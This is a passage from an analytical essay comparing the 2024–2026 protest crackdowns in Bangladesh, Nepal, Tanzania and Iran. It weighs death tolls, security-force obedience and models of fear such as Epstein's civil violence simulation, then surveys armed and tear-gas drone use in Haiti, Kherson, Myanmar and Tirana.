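Iran's protests were far more widespread than Tanzania's. They began on December 28, 2025, when merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops over the collapse of the currency, and within days people were calling for the end of the Islamic Republic. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), compiled for officials who decide asylum claims, describes the unrest as Iran's largest wave of protest since 1979. By mid-January, monitors had recorded protests at 585 locations in 186 cities. On January 30, HRANA, a news agency run by human rights activists in the United States, reported a total of 660 incidents in 203 cities in *Day Thirty-Four of the Protests*.

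The Iranian government can use several forces against protesters. The police deal with ordinary unrest. The Revolutionary Guards are a second army, founded after the 1979 revolution to protect the new system, with their own ground troops and intelligence service. They also control the Basij, a volunteer militia with branches in neighbourhoods, workplaces and universities. The Basij provides extra manpower, and its members often know the protesters they face. A ruler with such forces does not have to rely on the regular army's conscripts, who might refuse to shoot.

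At first these forces killed people without stopping the protests. On January 3 Guards and Basij members fired on a crowd in Malekshahi, a small town in the west, and killed several people, but the protests did not peak until January 8. Some accounts from early January described security units as overstretched. That is plausible, because analysts cited by the UK government counted 31 protests on December 31 and 70 on January 2, mostly in small and medium-sized towns, and a unit cannot police two towns at once. Some reports also said that the government brought in militiamen from abroad. If the reports are true, the government may have been short of men or doubted that enough of its own would fire.

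On January 8 the authorities cut off the internet and the telephones, and over the next few days the security forces killed far more people than any of the other three governments did. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* describes footage of men firing heavy weapons from rooftops in Mashhad on January 11. There were far fewer protests between January 11 and 13, and the UK government knew of only one between January 14 and 28.

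The blackout made it harder for protesters to arrange where to meet or learn whether people in the next district were still out. On January 17 internet traffic was still about 2 per cent of normal. Security forces also reportedly flew surveillance drones to follow crowds and identify people for arrest. The drones let the men on the ground see more, which helps when units are thinly spread, but men still had to make the arrests. Everything happened within a week, so we can't tell how much the shooting contributed to the protests' collapse compared with the blackout, the drones or the arrests. Mezopotamya Agency's *HRANA 50th day report* reports 53,552 arrests by mid-February.

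### How many people died in Iran?

The Iranian government says 3,117 people were killed and, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran says people killed during nationwide protests* (2026), described 2,427 of them as "martyrs", meaning members of the security forces or innocent bystanders. That would leave only 690 protesters. But Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* (2026) had already documented 3,428 dead protesters by mid-January, in just 15 of the 31 provinces. The Norway-based organisation then stopped publishing daily figures because the blackout kept it from checking cases to its usual standard.

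HRANA's count is the best minimum estimate of the death toll. After fifty days it had confirmed 7,015 deaths: 6,734 people killed by the security forces, 214 members of those forces, and 67 civilians who had not been protesting. It then published 7,007 names, with dates and cities, according to AvaToday's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026). A list of names is more credible than a total alone because anyone can check it.

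The true number may be much higher. HRANA was still investigating another 11,744 deaths, and if it confirmed them all, the total would be nearly 19,000, within the UK government's range of 12,000 to 20,000 for mid-January. The television channel Iran International claimed more than 36,500 deaths on January 8 and 9 alone, but Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* reports that figure as unverified.

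The killing in Isfahan was clearly enormous, but the highest local estimates are too uncertain to treat as counts. Iran Human Rights' *Widespread Killing of Protesters in Isfahan* (2026) cites a source who said that five hospitals in the city had recorded more than 2,000 deaths in two days. The same source's figures for five named hospitals add up to between 750 and 1,070, though these may not be the same five. Two other people said that the city's forensic office had registered at least 1,600 deaths.

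### How the war confuses the Iranian case

New protests began in Iran on February 21, only about five weeks after the government had suppressed the earlier ones. A week later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Ali Khamenei's 36 years as supreme leader ended that day, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. The attack quickly ended the protests, according to The Times of Israel's *Protesters rally in southwestern Iran after 13 refinery workers killed* (2026).

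The war makes it very hard to say how long the January killings would have kept people at home. People under bombardment have other reasons to stay off the streets, and a government at war can treat protesters as traitors. But the attacks also weakened the government and might have encouraged an uprising that the January killings had made impossible. The fighting did not end in the spring. HRANA's *Ten-Day Report on the New Wave of Attacks on Iran* lists 376 incidents in 15 provinces between July 8 and 17.

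In November 2026 Iran's government was still in power and still punishing people for the January protests. The UN's special rapporteur on Iran said it had executed at least 39 people in connection with them, at least five in public. Small protests broke out in Isfahan in July before one of these public hangings. On November 17 a crowd gathered in Abdanan, a mainly Kurdish town of about 24,000 people, after 13 oil and gas workers died in a bus crash. Bianet's *İran* cites an Iranian agency's estimate that the crowd grew from 200 or 300 to 1,000. Some chanted "Death to the dictator", and special police used tear gas.

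Abdanan had been one of the centres of protest in January, so its people knew what the government might do. If the estimate is right, about one in 24 of them turned out anyway. But this was rare, and it took a fatal accident and a funeral to bring people out. The government has mostly kept the streets empty, though arrests, executions and a war have helped it a great deal.

### Obedience against numbers

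The table compares the four crackdowns. The death rates use round figures for population.

| | Bangladesh, 2024 | Nepal, 2025 | Tanzania, 2025 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 1,400 (OHCHR) | 19 on the first day; at least 76 in two days (Human Rights Watch) | At least 518 (government commission) | 3,117 (government); at least 7,015 (HRANA, in Mezopotamya Agency) |
| Deaths per million inhabitants | About 8 | About 2.5 | At least 7 | 35 by the government's count; at least 78 by HRANA's |
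| Forces used | Police, paramilitaries, border guards and 27,000 soldiers | Police; the army only late on the second day | Police and soldiers, number unknown | Police, Revolutionary Guards and Basij, number unknown |
| Places with protest | Dhaka and many other cities | Kathmandu and a few towns, then the whole country | Several cities; deaths in at least 11 regions | 203 cities by January 30 (HRANA) |
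| Communications | Internet off July 18–23 and on August 5 | Ban on 26 platforms, lifted after the first day | Internet off | Internet and telephones off from January 8 |
| Obedience | Police kept shooting; the army mostly stood by on the last day | Police shot; the army came late, for unclear reasons | No large refusal known | No large refusal known |
| Outcome | Prime minister fled | Prime minister resigned | President stayed | Government survived; at war from February 28 |

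The number of deaths does not explain which governments survived. Bangladesh and Tanzania lost about the same share of their people, if the Tanzanian commission's death count is roughly right, yet Bangladesh's government fell and Tanzania's survived. Internet blackouts do not explain it either, since Hasina imposed one in Bangladesh and still fell. Iran's government survived with by far the highest death rate, which would fit the idea that very severe repression works where moderate repression fails, but Tanzania's government survived with a rate about a tenth as high.

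Whether the security forces obeyed orders fits the outcomes better. The two governments whose forces are not known to have refused on a large scale survived, while in Bangladesh the army stood aside and the prime minister lost power within hours. Nepal fits this pattern only if the army's delay was a kind of refusal, which nobody has shown.

Even in Bangladesh, it is hard to say whether soldiers' refusal to shoot brought Hasina down or whether they refused because she was already falling. Soldiers have good reason to stop obeying a ruler who is about to lose power. One police commander told OHCHR that the army knew early on August 5 that Hasina was finished, while the police were still out defending her. Crowds killed officers in several places, and attackers damaged or destroyed 450 of the country's 639 police stations. An officer who expects such attacks may refuse to shoot because the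 crowd is already winning. In that case the size of the crowd caused the refusal, and someone who looked only at the final day would overstate how much obedience affected the outcome.

The size of the forces on paper explains less. By the usual estimates, Bangladesh's army is about twice as large as Tanzania's relative to population, yet Bangladesh's government fell and Tanzania's survived. Iran's forces were the largest of the four, with perhaps 190,000 Revolutionary Guards and several hundred thousand Basij members available for call-up. If 600,000 Basij had turned out, which is a generous guess, the two forces together would have had fewer than 9 members for every 1,000 Iranians. Quinlivan's rule for stabilising a country is 20 per 1,000. Iran's government seems to have suppressed a nationwide movement, at least for some weeks, with less than half of that, though this count leaves out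 the police.

Numbers may still explain why Hasina fell and Tanzania's government survived, if only loyal forces are counted. After the army stepped aside, Hasina had only the police and some of the paramilitaries against hundreds of thousands of people. The crowds in Tanzania appear to have been much smaller. But this explanation overlaps heavily with the one based on refusals, because each unit that refuses also shrinks the loyal force. On August 5 the refusals and the huge crowd happened together, and either might have been enough to bring Hasina down.

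We cannot fully separate the effects of obedience and force size using these four cases, because none of the governments had a small force that obeyed completely and faced protests in many cities at once. Iran's force was obedient, as far as anyone knows, but also very large. Tanzania's may have been fairly small, but we do not know how many men it used or how many people they faced. Like other lists of well-known crackdowns, this list of four also leaves out movements that ended with the first shots.

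Bangladesh gives some evidence that the shooters needed the other troops around them, which was only a possibility in Beijing. In July the police fired on the highway under the army's protection and cleared the road. On August 5 they lost without that protection, even though they shot more people.

The protests in Iran ended too soon to show how long the government's forces would have lasted. Those forces covered some two hundred cities, and reports of overstretched units had appeared even before the killing peaked. The crowds were gone within about a week of that peak.

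## How could fear of a small force outweigh the size of a crowd?

Even by the highest estimates of the death toll, the great majority of the Iranians who protested in January 2026 survived. If fear then kept them at home, they feared something that had been unlikely to happen to any one of them. Social scientists have built simple models of how people weigh such risks. The argument that a small force could deter a large crowd is most precise in these models, which also make its assumptions easier to see.

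### Safety in numbers

Suppose soldiers can harm K people before a crowd of N people gets away. The average risk to each member is K/N. If K is 50, the risk is one in ten in a crowd of 500 and one in a thousand in a crowd of 50,000, so everyone who joins makes the others a little safer. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, likewise assumed that each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows.

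This dilution describes only the average risk, and some people in a crowd are in much more danger than others. K may also rise with N, because a shot into a dense crowd is more likely to hit somebody. And if a crowd becomes ten times as large while the force facing it becomes ten times as deadly, each member's risk stays the same.

### Who goes first

A crowd can protect people only once it exists, so somebody has to take the risk of starting it. The sociologist Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must already have joined before that person will. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold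 of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join him.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share rioting now, then the share rioting a moment later is F(r). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

A little fear could have the same effect as changing that one person. If the sight of the police raises everyone's threshold by one, nobody will go first, and the square stays quiet even though all 100 people are nearly as ready to riot as before. A small force might therefore prevent a crowd that it could not disperse. But the quiet would be fragile, because if one outsider with nothing to lose broke a window, all 100 would follow.

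The economist Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to revolutions. He argued that people hide their dislike of a government while it looks strong, which he called preference falsification, and reveal it as open opposition grows. Quiet streets therefore don't show how close a country is to an uprising. The first crowd may also form by accident. *Modeling civil violence* (Epstein, 2002) repeats Kuran's description of Petrograd in February 1917, when people queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and women celebrating Women's Day were in the streets at once. The monarchy fell within four days. Funerals brought people together in a similar way in Daraa in 2011 and Abdanan in 2026.

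### Epstein's model

Epstein combined grievance, fear and safety in numbers in a computer simulation of people and police on a grid. Each simulated person has a level of hardship, H, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Everyone regards the government as equally legitimate, and L, its legitimacy, also lies between 0 and 1. A person's grievance is:

G = H × (1 − L)

Each person then estimates the chance of arrest, P, from the number of police (C) and active rebels (A) in view, counting himself as a rebel:

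P = 1 − exp(−k × C/A)

He multiplies P by his own aversion to risk, R, which is another random number between 0 and 1. He rebels if his grievance exceeds the result by more than a threshold, T, which Epstein set at 0.1:

G − R × P > T

Epstein chose k so that P would be about 0.9 when one officer faces one rebel, which gives k = 2.3. *Phase diagram in a one-dimensional civil disorder model* (Ormazábal, Urbina and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula and value. The table applies the formula to ten police officers.

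| Rebels in view of ten police | Chance of arrest, P | Severity needed to match one officer per rebel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 1 | Slightly under 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.21 | About 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | About 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | About 390 |

For large crowds, this is dilution again. P is close to 2.3 × C/A, as if each officer could catch 2.3 people, so a crowd ten times as big means a tenth of the risk to each person. Very small crowds are different. With ten officers, the risk to each rebel falls only from near certainty to 0.9 as the number of rebels grows from one to ten. Ten officers can therefore frighten the first rebel almost as much as a thousand could, although they hardly frighten the thousandth rebel. If a small force can keep people at home through fear, its best chance is before they have gathered.

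### What killing adds

The argument that a ruler needs only one unit willing to kill concerns the last column of the table. Suppose people respond to the chance of punishment, P, multiplied by its severity, S, so that the fear term becomes R × P × S. With one officer for every hundred rebels, P is about a fortieth of what it is with one officer for every rebel. Punishment that people consider forty times as bad would make up the difference. That requirement isn't absurd, since many people would surely say death is at least forty times as bad as a few weeks in a cell.

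Guns may also raise P. At Amritsar, by the official figures, Dyer's fifty riflemen killed or wounded about thirty people each, far more than the 2.3 per officer that Epstein's k implies for a large crowd. A force that shoots can make harm more likely as well as worse, so it may need less than a fortyfold increase in severity.

Epstein's results neither support nor refute this, because the simulated people in all eight of his runs ignored the maximum jail term when deciding whether to rebel. That term was 15 rounds in some runs, 30 in one and infinite in three. Longer terms had an effect only by keeping past rebels off the streets.

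In an earlier version of the work, *Modeling Civil Violence*, Epstein, Steinbruner and Parker (2001) proposed accounting for severity by multiplying the fear term by J to the power α, where J is 1 plus the maximum sentence divided by a lifetime, and α lies between 0 and 1. They did not run the model with this term. Under it, a sentence of one whole lifetime would at most double the fear, and a fortyfold increase would take a sentence of at least 39 lifetimes. So the fortyfold figure follows from Epstein's formula for arrest only if one adds an untested term for severity.

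The table shows how adding severity to Epstein's equations could change the number of rebels at which an invented city settles. The city has a million people and 3,800 police, everyone can see the total numbers of police and rebels, and L starts at 0.82, as in one of Epstein's runs.

| Legitimacy, L | Severity, S | People who end up rebelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 1 | About 380,000 |
| 0.82 | 40 | About 440 |
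| 0.70 | 40 | About 1,700 |
| 0 | 40 | About 620,000 |

The second row shows the strongest result for a small force. When severity rises to 40, only about 20,000 of the 380,000 rebels are still willing to stay out. The same 3,800 police then face a much smaller crowd, so the risk to each person goes up and more people go home. This continues until only 440 people are left, who have strong grievances and fear almost nothing.

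I would not read much into the 440. In the model's city, every rebel sees every officer and the police can be everywhere at once, which a small force in a real city cannot manage. Less obviously, the model is also biased towards fear because grievance can never exceed 1, while severity has no upper limit.

### When fear disappears

The result also depends on perceived risk falling smoothly as a crowd grows, which later modellers have doubted. NetLogo, a free program for building such simulations, includes *Rebellion*, a widely used version of Epstein's model. According to *Rebellion*, Epstein's printed formula does not produce his sudden bursts of rebellion separated by long periods of calm. The NetLogo version produces them by rounding C/A down to a whole number. The chance of arrest is then about 0.9 or more while the police at least equal the rebels in view, and zero once the rebels outnumber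 them. Thron and Jackson (2015), in *Practicality of Agent-Based Modeling of Civil Violence*, also found that the original formula produces no outbursts.

Lemos (2016), in *On Agent-Based Modelling of Large Scale Conflict Against a Central Authority*, ran a simplified version of the model with and without the rounding. About 2 per cent of the population rebelled under Epstein's formula, compared with 44 per cent under the rounded one. Lemos calls the mechanism "massive fear loss".

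If fear does vanish like this, greater severity cannot restore it, since forty times zero is still zero. In the invented city, rounding would mean that the same police could prevent a crowd from forming but could not disperse a large one that already had. With severity at 40, empty streets would stay almost empty, because the few hundred people willing to go out would be easy to catch. But if some 440,000 people were already out, they would all stay, because none of them would expect arrest.

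It is uncertain which version is closer to how people behave. Lemos asks whether massive fear loss is real or a mathematical artefact, and argues that the existence of huge uprisings makes it plausible. He also varied the ratio of police to rebels at which fear disappears. When fear disappeared only once rebels outnumbered police by at least two to one, rebellions took up less than 5 per cent of the time. When it disappeared at slightly more than one officer per rebel, they took up about 26 per cent.

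The crowds in Gaza and Dhaka kept coming although they could see soldiers or police shooting. They seem to have lost their fear rather than carefully estimated P, though they may have been afraid but even more angry. At Amritsar almost everyone ran, although the crowd outnumbered the riflemen by at least a hundred to one. So a rule that fear always vanishes once people outnumber the police can't be right for gunfire.

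Thron and Jackson have broader objections. The simulated police wander at random, and rebellions begin in places that officers happen to have left, whereas real riots tend to follow an event that outrages people. About a third of the people involved in a simulated outburst end up in jail, far more than in real riots. Nobody has measured T or shown that grievance is hardship multiplied by illegitimacy. They think the model is useful for understanding general patterns but unsuitable for predicting numbers. Epstein did not claim to have measured its variables.

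Epstein's police also never change sides, so even the figure of 440 for the invented city depends on perfectly obedient police. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* relaxes this assumption in a later simulation, where the security forces and the powerful people on whom a government relies can defect.

### Is a worse punishment a better deterrent?

Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence does, according to reviews such as Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Multiplying the chance of punishment by its severity misses this difference, because doubling the severity then makes up for halving the chance.

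The α that Epstein and his colleagues proposed can represent this. If α is 1, doubling the severity of a punishment doubles the fear, but if α is a half, the severity has to quadruple to have the same effect. Offsetting a ratio of one officer per hundred rebels would then take a punishment about 1,600 times as bad instead of forty, and it is hard to say what that would mean.

But most of the research on crime compares longer prison terms with shorter ones, and the extra years of a long sentence are far in the future, whereas the danger of being shot is immediate. People also tend to exaggerate small chances of something vivid and terrible, so the threat of death may frighten them more than its probability warrants. The finding about prison sentences is therefore a good reason to distrust the figure of forty, but only weak evidence of what the right figure would be.

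Some evidence from protests suggests that harsher tactics deter more. *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* (Castro, 2024) used daily data on police tactics and protests in Chile from October 2019. Protest tended to increase after arrests, the only tactic available to Epstein's police, and to decrease in the days after police used rubber bullets. Castro stresses that the most dangerous tactics reduced protest gradually, through repeated use. If the same is true of killing, a force that can strike only once would miss much of the deterrent effect.

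The Chilean results are correlations, and police may use rubber bullets and make arrests on different kinds of days. The police were also not trying to kill large numbers of people. Even if they deterred some protest from one day to the next, the protests continued for almost five months, until the pandemic.

### Anger

Repression can also make people angrier, which Epstein's model represents as a lower legitimacy, L. The effect depends heavily on how fast legitimacy falls. In one run, he reduced it from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps, and no large rebellion followed because the police arrested the angriest people a few at a time. In another, he cut it from 0.9 to 0.7 all at once. Many people then rebelled together, which lowered the risk for everyone else, and the rebellion grew very quickly. A massacre that becomes widely known is much more like the sudden cut.

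In the invented city, anger would have to be very strong to undo a fortyfold rise in severity. Cutting legitimacy (L) from 0.82 to 0.70 raises the number of rebels from 440 to 1,700, which is still a tiny crowd. Mass protest returns only when legitimacy falls almost to zero. This is largely because Epstein's scale puts a ceiling on grievance, so it can't represent the anger of a parent whose child was killed by the police and who may care about little else.

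In Thron and Jackson's simulations, anger mattered more than fear. When they raised the share of people who would ever join a rebellion from 60 to 100 per cent, large outbursts became about a thousand times as frequent. When they made fear easier to lose, through a 10 per cent cut in the number of rebels per officer needed to embolden others, outbursts became only about 25 per cent more frequent. Killing could therefore do a government more harm than good if it brings in people who would otherwise never have protested, as the beatings in Gwangju did.

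Researchers disagree about when repression angers people more than it frightens them. Castro describes one line of research in which open, widespread repression turns bystanders into protesters because they can see that it is unjust, and another in which it frightens them and keeps activists from organising. Wendy Pearlman, whom Castro cites, attributes people's willingness to protest under fire during the Arab Spring partly to emotions such as indignation. These findings are compatible if the same killing mostly angers some people and mostly frightens others, which would also help explain why the observed rates of backfire vary so much.

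### Is it safer to stay at home?

The models leave out the danger of not protesting. As Kalyvas argued about civil war, violence deters people only if they think obeying is safer. In a model like Epstein's, one can call the chance of the same harm to a person who stays at home Q. The fear that holds someone back is then:

R × (P − Q) × S

If Q equals P, no amount of severity will keep anyone at home. If Q is larger than P, more severe violence gives people more reason to go out. Even a small Q matters when the force is small, because P is then small too. With one officer for every hundred rebels, P is about 0.023. If people think the chance of the same harm at home is 0.01, the severity needed to match the deterrent effect of one officer per rebel rises from about forty times to about seventy times.

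Soldiers who fire only at a crowd can keep Q low without knowing who anybody is, because everyone they hit was there. That may be why information seems to matter less during a protest than in the civil wars Kalyvas studied. Castro found that whether repression in Chile was targeted or widespread did not determine whether it reduced protest. Chileans who stayed at home were mostly safe from both kinds, so this finding is consistent with Kalyvas and suggests that his condition is easier to meet while the violence is confined to the protest.

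This condition becomes harder to meet once the crowd has gone home, because a government that searches whole neighbourhoods and guesses who was there raises Q. Good information keeps Q low, and it also weakens dilution. A crowd protects its members partly because police can catch only so many people in one evening. If cameras have recorded their faces, the police can go on making arrests for months, so being one of ten thousand is less reassuring to someone who expects this. Thron and Jackson mention that many of the roughly 2,000 arrests over the London riots of 2011 were made afterwards using closed-circuit television.

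In Syria, government killings were more targeted in areas with better internet access, according to the political scientist Anita Gohdes's *Repression Technology* (2020). Gohdes classified records of the killings by whether the victims seemed to have been individual targets, then compared them with internet access in different areas. Violence was more indiscriminate where the government restricted access. She attributes this pattern to the government's use of online communication to find particular people.

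Internet access in Syria also depended on who controlled an area and how heavy the fighting was, so it may not have caused the whole difference. The study also doesn't show that the targeted killings deterred anybody, and by then the country was at war. But it suggests that governments make it harder for themselves to identify protesters when they cut off the internet during protests.

More direct evidence that surveillance reduces protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But China already had a very large police force to act on what the cameras recorded, so the study does not show how much the same cameras would help a government with only a few enforcers.

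## What have armed drones done so far against civilians and crowds?

There is no confirmed case of a government breaking a mass protest with armed drones. The nearest evidence comes from Haiti, where a small unit has used them against gangs since 2025, and from the wars in Ukraine and Myanmar. In November 2026 police in Albania apparently used drones to drop tear gas on a crowd, and protesters in Pakistan-administered Kashmir said security forces had attacked their camps with armed drones.

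Evidence from war and gang fighting is hard to apply to protest. Gangs and rebels shoot back. An army at war may also want the people it attacks to leave for good, whereas a ruler usually wants protesters to go back to work.

### Haiti

By mid-2025, gangs controlled about 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, and Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé had created a task force to attack them with small four-rotor drones carrying explosives. Vectus Global, a private military company led by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater, supports the task force. Human Rights Watch counted 141 drone operations between March 1, 2025, and January 21, 2026, according to findings quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). At least 1,243 people died, about nine per operation and nearly four a day, and 738 were injured.

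The government has not said how many people run the task force. It includes police officers, army officers and foreign contractors, according to the UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026). IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026) puts the Vectus contingent at nearly 200 people on a one-year contract. Not all of them fly drones, since the contract also covers "experienced fighters", as the US ambassador confirmed in JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* (2026).

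The quadcopters send live video to remote operators who control the strikes, according to Caribbean Net Roundup. People therefore choose the targets, but the public does not know whether police officers or contractors make the final decision. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International has asked the government to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

The strikes are supposed to be selective, and by the reported figures they mostly are. Human Rights Watch counted 43 adults among the dead who reportedly did not belong to a gang, and 17 children, together about 5 per cent of the total. That share depends on who decided which of the dead were gang members. The UN has said that up to half of all gang members are children, so if the dead had been typical of the gangs, hundreds of them would have been children. Operators may avoid hitting children, gangs may keep them away from the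 places that drones strike, or the count may miss many of them.

Strikes seem to have hit bystanders more often as the campaign went on. According to UN figures quoted by Small Wars Journal, drones and helicopters killed or injured 109 people outside the gangs from March 2025 to mid-January 2026, about ten a month. In the first three months of 2026, drones alone killed or injured 69, or 23 a month. In September 2025, a strike on a party attended by gang members in the Simon Pelé district killed children playing nearby. Residents told Human Rights Watch that the drones were a constant source of terror and that some people were afraid to leave home.

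The gangs stayed but became harder to see. Their leaders stopped appearing in public, moved constantly and made fewer attacks in daylight. Some gangs that had collected tolls at roadblocks, where a drone could find them, began noting which trucks passed and demanding the money later at the owners' premises. Gangs also sheltered among civilians, but this did not always stop the strikes.

In March 2026, after a year of strikes, the UN Panel of Experts on Haiti found that the campaign had slowed the gangs' advance in the capital but that security forces had not fully retaken any gang territory. All the top gang leaders were still at large, partly because contacts in the police and government warned them of coming operations. Where ground forces drove gangs back, too few personnel stayed to stop them from returning. One in four Haitians still lived under gang control, according to a UN report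 summarised in *Gangs tighten grip on Haiti despite more aggressive policing, UN report finds* (Pelaez-Fernandez and Morland, 2026).

The gangs also used civilian casualties from the strikes to strengthen their hold on neighbourhoods, and paid for funerals and medical care for residents killed or hurt in security operations. After one large operation, a gang killed 22 residents whom it suspected of helping the police. Kalyvas pointed out that informers need protection, and a drone does little to protect someone whose neighbours are in a gang.

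The government began to retake territory from gangs when many more soldiers arrived. On November 19, 2026, Haitian forces with armoured vehicles entered Martissant, a district on the main road from the capital to the south, while local media reported explosive drones in the area. According to El Nuevo Día's *Haití lanza operativo para expulsar a pandillas de corredor crucial* (2026), it was the first significant operation there since gangs took the district five years earlier. Two weeks later, Salvadoran troops, Haitian police and Vectus attacked Carrefour, where several gang leaders had felt safe. ABC News' *Forces snatch critical territory back from Haitian gangs as many celebrate* (2026) reports that the authorities said they had seized a power plant and the coast guard's headquarters. El Salvador had recently sent about 2,500 soldiers, more than twelve times the reported number of Vectus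 personnel.

This order of events suggests that drones could kill gang members and confine the rest, but that taking districts required ground troops. The drones may still have made the assault much easier by killing experienced fighters and keeping their leaders in hiding. In late November, Le Nouvelliste's *Les gangs vont-ils perdre des territoires conquis ?* (2026) reported that some gang leaders feared drones more than the plague. It is too early to know whether the state will keep the territory it took. *Brokers and patrons* (2026), from GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime, argues that gangs will re-form after such operations as long as their political and financial backers remain.

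Haiti is also poor evidence about crowds because the drones there target gang members, who have rifles, money and fortified houses. Unarmed protesters would probably be much easier to drive off a street, but killing them would be harder to justify. Many Haitians posted videos celebrating the attack on Carrefour, and a government that used the same drones on demonstrators could not expect that reaction.

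### Kherson

Russian drones have killed far fewer people in the Ukrainian city of Kherson than drones have in Haiti, but the attackers seem to have meant to frighten the whole population. Kherson lies on the right bank of the Dnipro river, opposite Russian forces. From July 2024, Russian forces attacked civilians there and in 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the river, according to UN Geneva (2025). The Kyiv Independent reported that the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine based its findings on 91 interviews, more than 300 videos and over 600 Telegram posts.

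Here too, people chose the targets. Brovko and Kovalenko, journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Babel, write that drone operators mainly attacked people in the streets or in vehicles and also struck ambulances. The commission concluded that the attacks were systematic, were part of a coordinated state policy, and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Russia denies deliberately attacking civilians. There is no public count of the operators who took part.

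The commission attributed roughly 150 civilian deaths to these attacks by May 2025, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*. That is about one death every two days across the whole stretch of river. A resident was therefore very unlikely to be killed on any one day, yet in October 2025 the commission described a "permanent climate of terror", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes*. By then the attacks covered more than 300 kilometres and three regions. The commission had also concluded that they were meant to drive people from their homes and amounted to forcible transfer, according to UN News (2025).

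Kherson is the best evidence so far that a few deaths from drone attacks can change how people live across a whole city. A drone operator can follow someone who has done nothing to attract attention, so people can be afraid even when they are not in a crowd. But the drones' effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the war, because Russian artillery and bombs were hitting the same places and most of Kherson's prewar population had left before the drone attacks began.

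The attackers also had an easier task than a ruler who wants obedience. Giving up a protest or obeying an order would not have protected people in Kherson. They had to leave to be safe, which suited an army trying to empty the area. A government that did the same in its own capital might clear the streets of protesters, but it would also lose bus drivers, shoppers and tax officials.

The attacks did not give Russia the territory either. The commission's October report described people fleeing land that Ukraine still held. Even with the drones, Russia would have had to send troops and officials across the river to govern the right bank.

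### The paramotor attack in Myanmar

The clearest recent case of an air attack on a political gathering involved a motorised paraglider, or paramotor. This very simple aircraft carries its pilot under a fabric wing, with an engine and propeller on his back or on a small frame. On the evening of October 6, 2025, people in Bon To, a village in central Myanmar, held a candlelight vigil during a full moon festival to call for the release of political prisoners and to oppose military conscription and a planned election. A paramotor dropped two bombs on them, according to Radio Free Asia's *Strike on festival protest in Myanmar kills at least 20, residents say* (2025).

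Estimates of the dead range from 20 to 40. Myanmar's shadow government counted 24 killed and 47 injured among about 100 people, according to Outlook India's *At Least 24 Killed In Myanmar Paraglider Bomb Attack On Anti-Junta Protest*. An organiser put the toll at 40 killed and 80 injured. That total exceeds the shadow government's estimate of the crowd, so either the crowd was larger or some of the casualties were elsewhere in the village, where Myanmar Witness' *Candlelight protest turns deadly* (2025) reports that the attack damaged homes and a school. The military has previously denied targeting civilians, according to Arab News' *At least 20 killed in Myanmar junta attack* (2025).

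By the shadow government's figures, the bombs killed or injured about seven in ten people at the vigil, a far higher share than in any of the crowds that soldiers fired on at Amritsar or Gaza. But the vigil was small and took place during a civil war, in an area where armed resistance groups were active, according to Amnesty International's *Myanmar*. We can infer little from the attack about a crowd of 100,000 in a capital that the government controls.

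The bombing shows that a government can attack a gathering without sending soldiers to it. The army had been fighting for years to regain this part of the country, so soldiers travelling by road might have met armed resistance. A pilot could fly over that resistance, but he could not stay in the village to arrest organisers or stop another vigil. He could also have refused to fly or dropped his bombs in a field, so the government still needed someone willing to kill.

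### Tear gas from drones in Tirana

In Albania the drones supported an ordinary police operation. Protests against a planned luxury resort on the coast had begun in late May 2026 and grown into demands that the prime minister, Edi Rama, resign. On November 28, Independence Day, thousands marched in the capital, Tirana. Some masked protesters threw stones and petrol bombs, broke windows in government buildings and tried to reach Rama's office. Police used water cannon, rubber bullets and tear gas to push them back.

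Several outlets reported that police also dropped tear gas from drones onto the crowd. The evidence is mostly video, including footage published by the Albanian site Panorama and cited by TSN's *Протесты переросли в кровавые стычки*. Protesters brought down at least one drone and smashed it in the street, according to ATV's *Невјероватне сцене из Тиране* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Demonstrationen in Tirana* (2026) confirms that police used tear gas and water cannon but does not mention drones. The videos make it likely that drones dropped gas, but do not show who gave the order or how much a person controlled each release.

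Police kept the crowd from taking the main government buildings, but they had more than 2,000 officers on duty in the city, according to Newsbomb's *Σκηνές χάους στα Τίρανα ανήμερα της εθνικής επετείου* (2026). In some places the crowd forced water cannon vehicles to retreat. It is hard to credit the outcome to a few drones. The movement did not end that day either. Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026) reported the following day that protesters had promised to continue until Rama resigned.

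Israel had already used tear gas from the air at the Gaza fence in 2018. The crowd in Tirana treated the drone as something to pull down, and protesters also destroyed street surveillance cameras. Since tear gas rarely kills, neither case shows what people would do if they expected the next drone to carry a bomb. They might be less bold, or they might be angrier.

### The allegations in Kashmir

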